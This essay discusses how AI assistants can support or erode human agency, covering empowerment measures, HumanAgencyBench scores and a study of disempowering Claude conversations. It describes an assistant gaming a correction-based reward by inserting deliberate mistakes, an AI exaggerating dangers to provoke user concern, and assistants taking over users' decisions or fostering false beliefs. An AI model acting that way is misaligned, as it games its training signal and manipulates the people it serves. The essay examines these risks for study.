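Empowerment, as originally defined, measures how much a person's choices could affect the outcome. A university officer who can choose among eight policies has 3 bits of empowerment, whether or not she cares which one the university adopts. Ellis and colleagues use a variant, effective empowerment, based on how the person actually behaves. It shows whether her choices vary, but not why.

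| Officer with eight policies available | Information her choices could carry | Information they do carry |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a policy at random each year | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Studies all eight each year and keeps the same one for good reasons | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Keeps the same one because she doesn't care | 3 bits | 0 bits |

Heitzig and Potham's measure can detect one kind of passivity, because their 2025 version lets the AI model people as acting partly from habit. If the officer keeps the default policy nine times out of ten regardless of what she wants, she is certain to get the default if she wants it, but has a 10% chance of getting any one of the other seven policies. Her power falls from 3 bits to about 0.1, so the AI has a reason to help her break the habit. But the calculation considers every goal she might have, so it can represent a person who fails to act on a goal but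 not a person who has none.

A measure of motivation would have to predict what people would do if the AI began to act against their goals, because those who care and those who don't can behave the same way until then. It would have to account for the time and effort that checking takes, or an overworked officer would score the same as an indifferent one. It would also have to distinguish goals people formed themselves from goals the AI gave them, and count a considered decision to leave something alone as a sign of motivation rather than apathy. Planting errors in a workplace to see whether people catch them tests part of this, but no one has a convincing way to do all of it from a record of conversations.

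Even a fairly good measure could be dangerous as a reward. If an assistant earned a point whenever a user corrected it, it could earn more by making obvious mistakes. If it made 20 mistakes in 1,000 answers and the user caught half, it would earn 10 points. Adding 100 silly mistakes that anyone would notice would raise its score to about 110. Rewarding signs of concern instead could teach it to exaggerate dangers or provoke quarrels, because frightened and angry people have strong views about what should happen. Users would seem more motivated, but the AI would be deciding what they cared about.

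### How assistants treat people's decisions

Such measures are safer to use for diagnosis than for training. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour they consider supportive of human agency. One AI model wrote 500 simulated requests for each kind, and another scored the answers by deducting points for specified faults.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
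|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a fondness for palindromes, ahead of something like money | 42% |
| Correcting misinformation | Includes one false statement in a dense paragraph | 40% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | Asks the AI to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39% |
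| Encouraging learning | Asks for guidance without being told the answer | 34% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Asks the AI to be, for example, a romantic partner or financial adviser | 33% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about today's models, but the differences between them are more informative. Anthropic's models did best overall and were the most likely to leave important decisions to the user (60%, against 18% for xAI's), but they did worst at respecting unusual values. On social boundaries, several Claude 3.5 models scored around 90%, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. More capable models therefore don't necessarily support agency better, and a developer's newer models can lack a behaviour that its older ones had.

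People disagree about what supports agency. In a study where 468 people rated a sample of the answers, the AI judge agreed with their average rating better than individual raters agreed with each other. The tests also build in debatable assumptions. For example, an AI loses points if it chooses between two jobs for a stressed user who begs it to, even though she may know quite well what she is doing. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users may prefer low-scoring assistants, and warn developers not to treat the scores as targets.

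Simulated users can't regret anything, so studies of real conversations are a useful complement. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using AI classifiers so that researchers did not have to read them. It looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, lead her to make value judgements that aren't really hers, or lead her to act against her values. Anthropic calls the potential for these effects severe when the AI's role is so extensive that it fundamentally compromises the person's judgement.

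Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 conversations. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

There were also signs of actual harm. In about one conversation in 5,600, people seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that the AI wrote for them, often to a partner or relative, and later told it things like "it wasn't me". In about one conversation in 2,100, people seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and most of them expressed no regret. Both rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets following advice may never go back and say so.

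Users mostly asked for this kind of help, and conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell well below average where people showed signs of having acted against their values or made value judgements that weren't really theirs, but not where they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. A developer that trained its AI on immediate ratings could therefore reward it for taking over people's decisions. *Who's in Charge?* also tested a model that Anthropic uses to predict which answers people prefer, on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers. Selecting the answers the model rated highest did not much change how often they were disempowering.

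By the study's definition, neither deferring to an AI nor losing a skill is disempowering in itself. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS does not count as disempowered. This avoids treating every convenience as a harm, but it also means the study can't detect indifference, because a person who has no view about a question and accepts the AI's answer has not acted against her values.

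### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their models should treat users. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, but someone who has said she wants to improve might. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec focus more on keeping the assistant from steering users. They tell it to inform people rather than influence them, and to pursue no agenda of its own.

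Anthropic's test covers more cases, including a user who eagerly asks for help she will later regret. But the AI has to guess what she would think on reflection, and it could be condescending if it guesses wrong. A rule against steering is easier to check but gives less guidance about someone who asks to be steered.

### Is it paternalistic to keep people deciding?

A woman who asks an AI to write a condolence letter has already decided what she wants done. If the AI instead asks questions to help her find her own words, it puts its opinion of what is good for her above hers. This would be hardest on people who most need help, such as someone with dyslexia filling in a benefits form. Overriding people's choices to protect their ability to choose also seems self-defeating. *Who's in Charge?* itself accepts that safety should come before empowerment when someone is in acute crisis.

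The best reply is that an AI can do the work without making the decision. It could write the whole letter and ask the user only whether to mention her quarrel with the dead man. She can turn such questions off, and turn them on again later. A student who wants to keep her skills could tell the AI in advance to make her attempt each problem first, much as people set an alarm clock because they know they won't want to get up. The AI would then be withholding help at her request.

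This approach does more to protect the ability to decide than the wish to decide. A person who turns off every question may gradually stop caring about the answers, and an AI that respects her choice will let that happen. In her private life, that seems acceptable, because the alternative is to have a machine supervise her character.

The objection has much less force when the decision affects other people, because paternalism means interfering with someone for her own good. If a university sets its admissions tool to wait until the officer has recorded her own view, it does so for the applicants, and the officer can't give up their interest in a careful decision. A voter who asks an AI how to vote is a harder case. Her vote affects everyone, but a company whose AI decided which voters had thought hard enough would gain a good deal of influence over elections.
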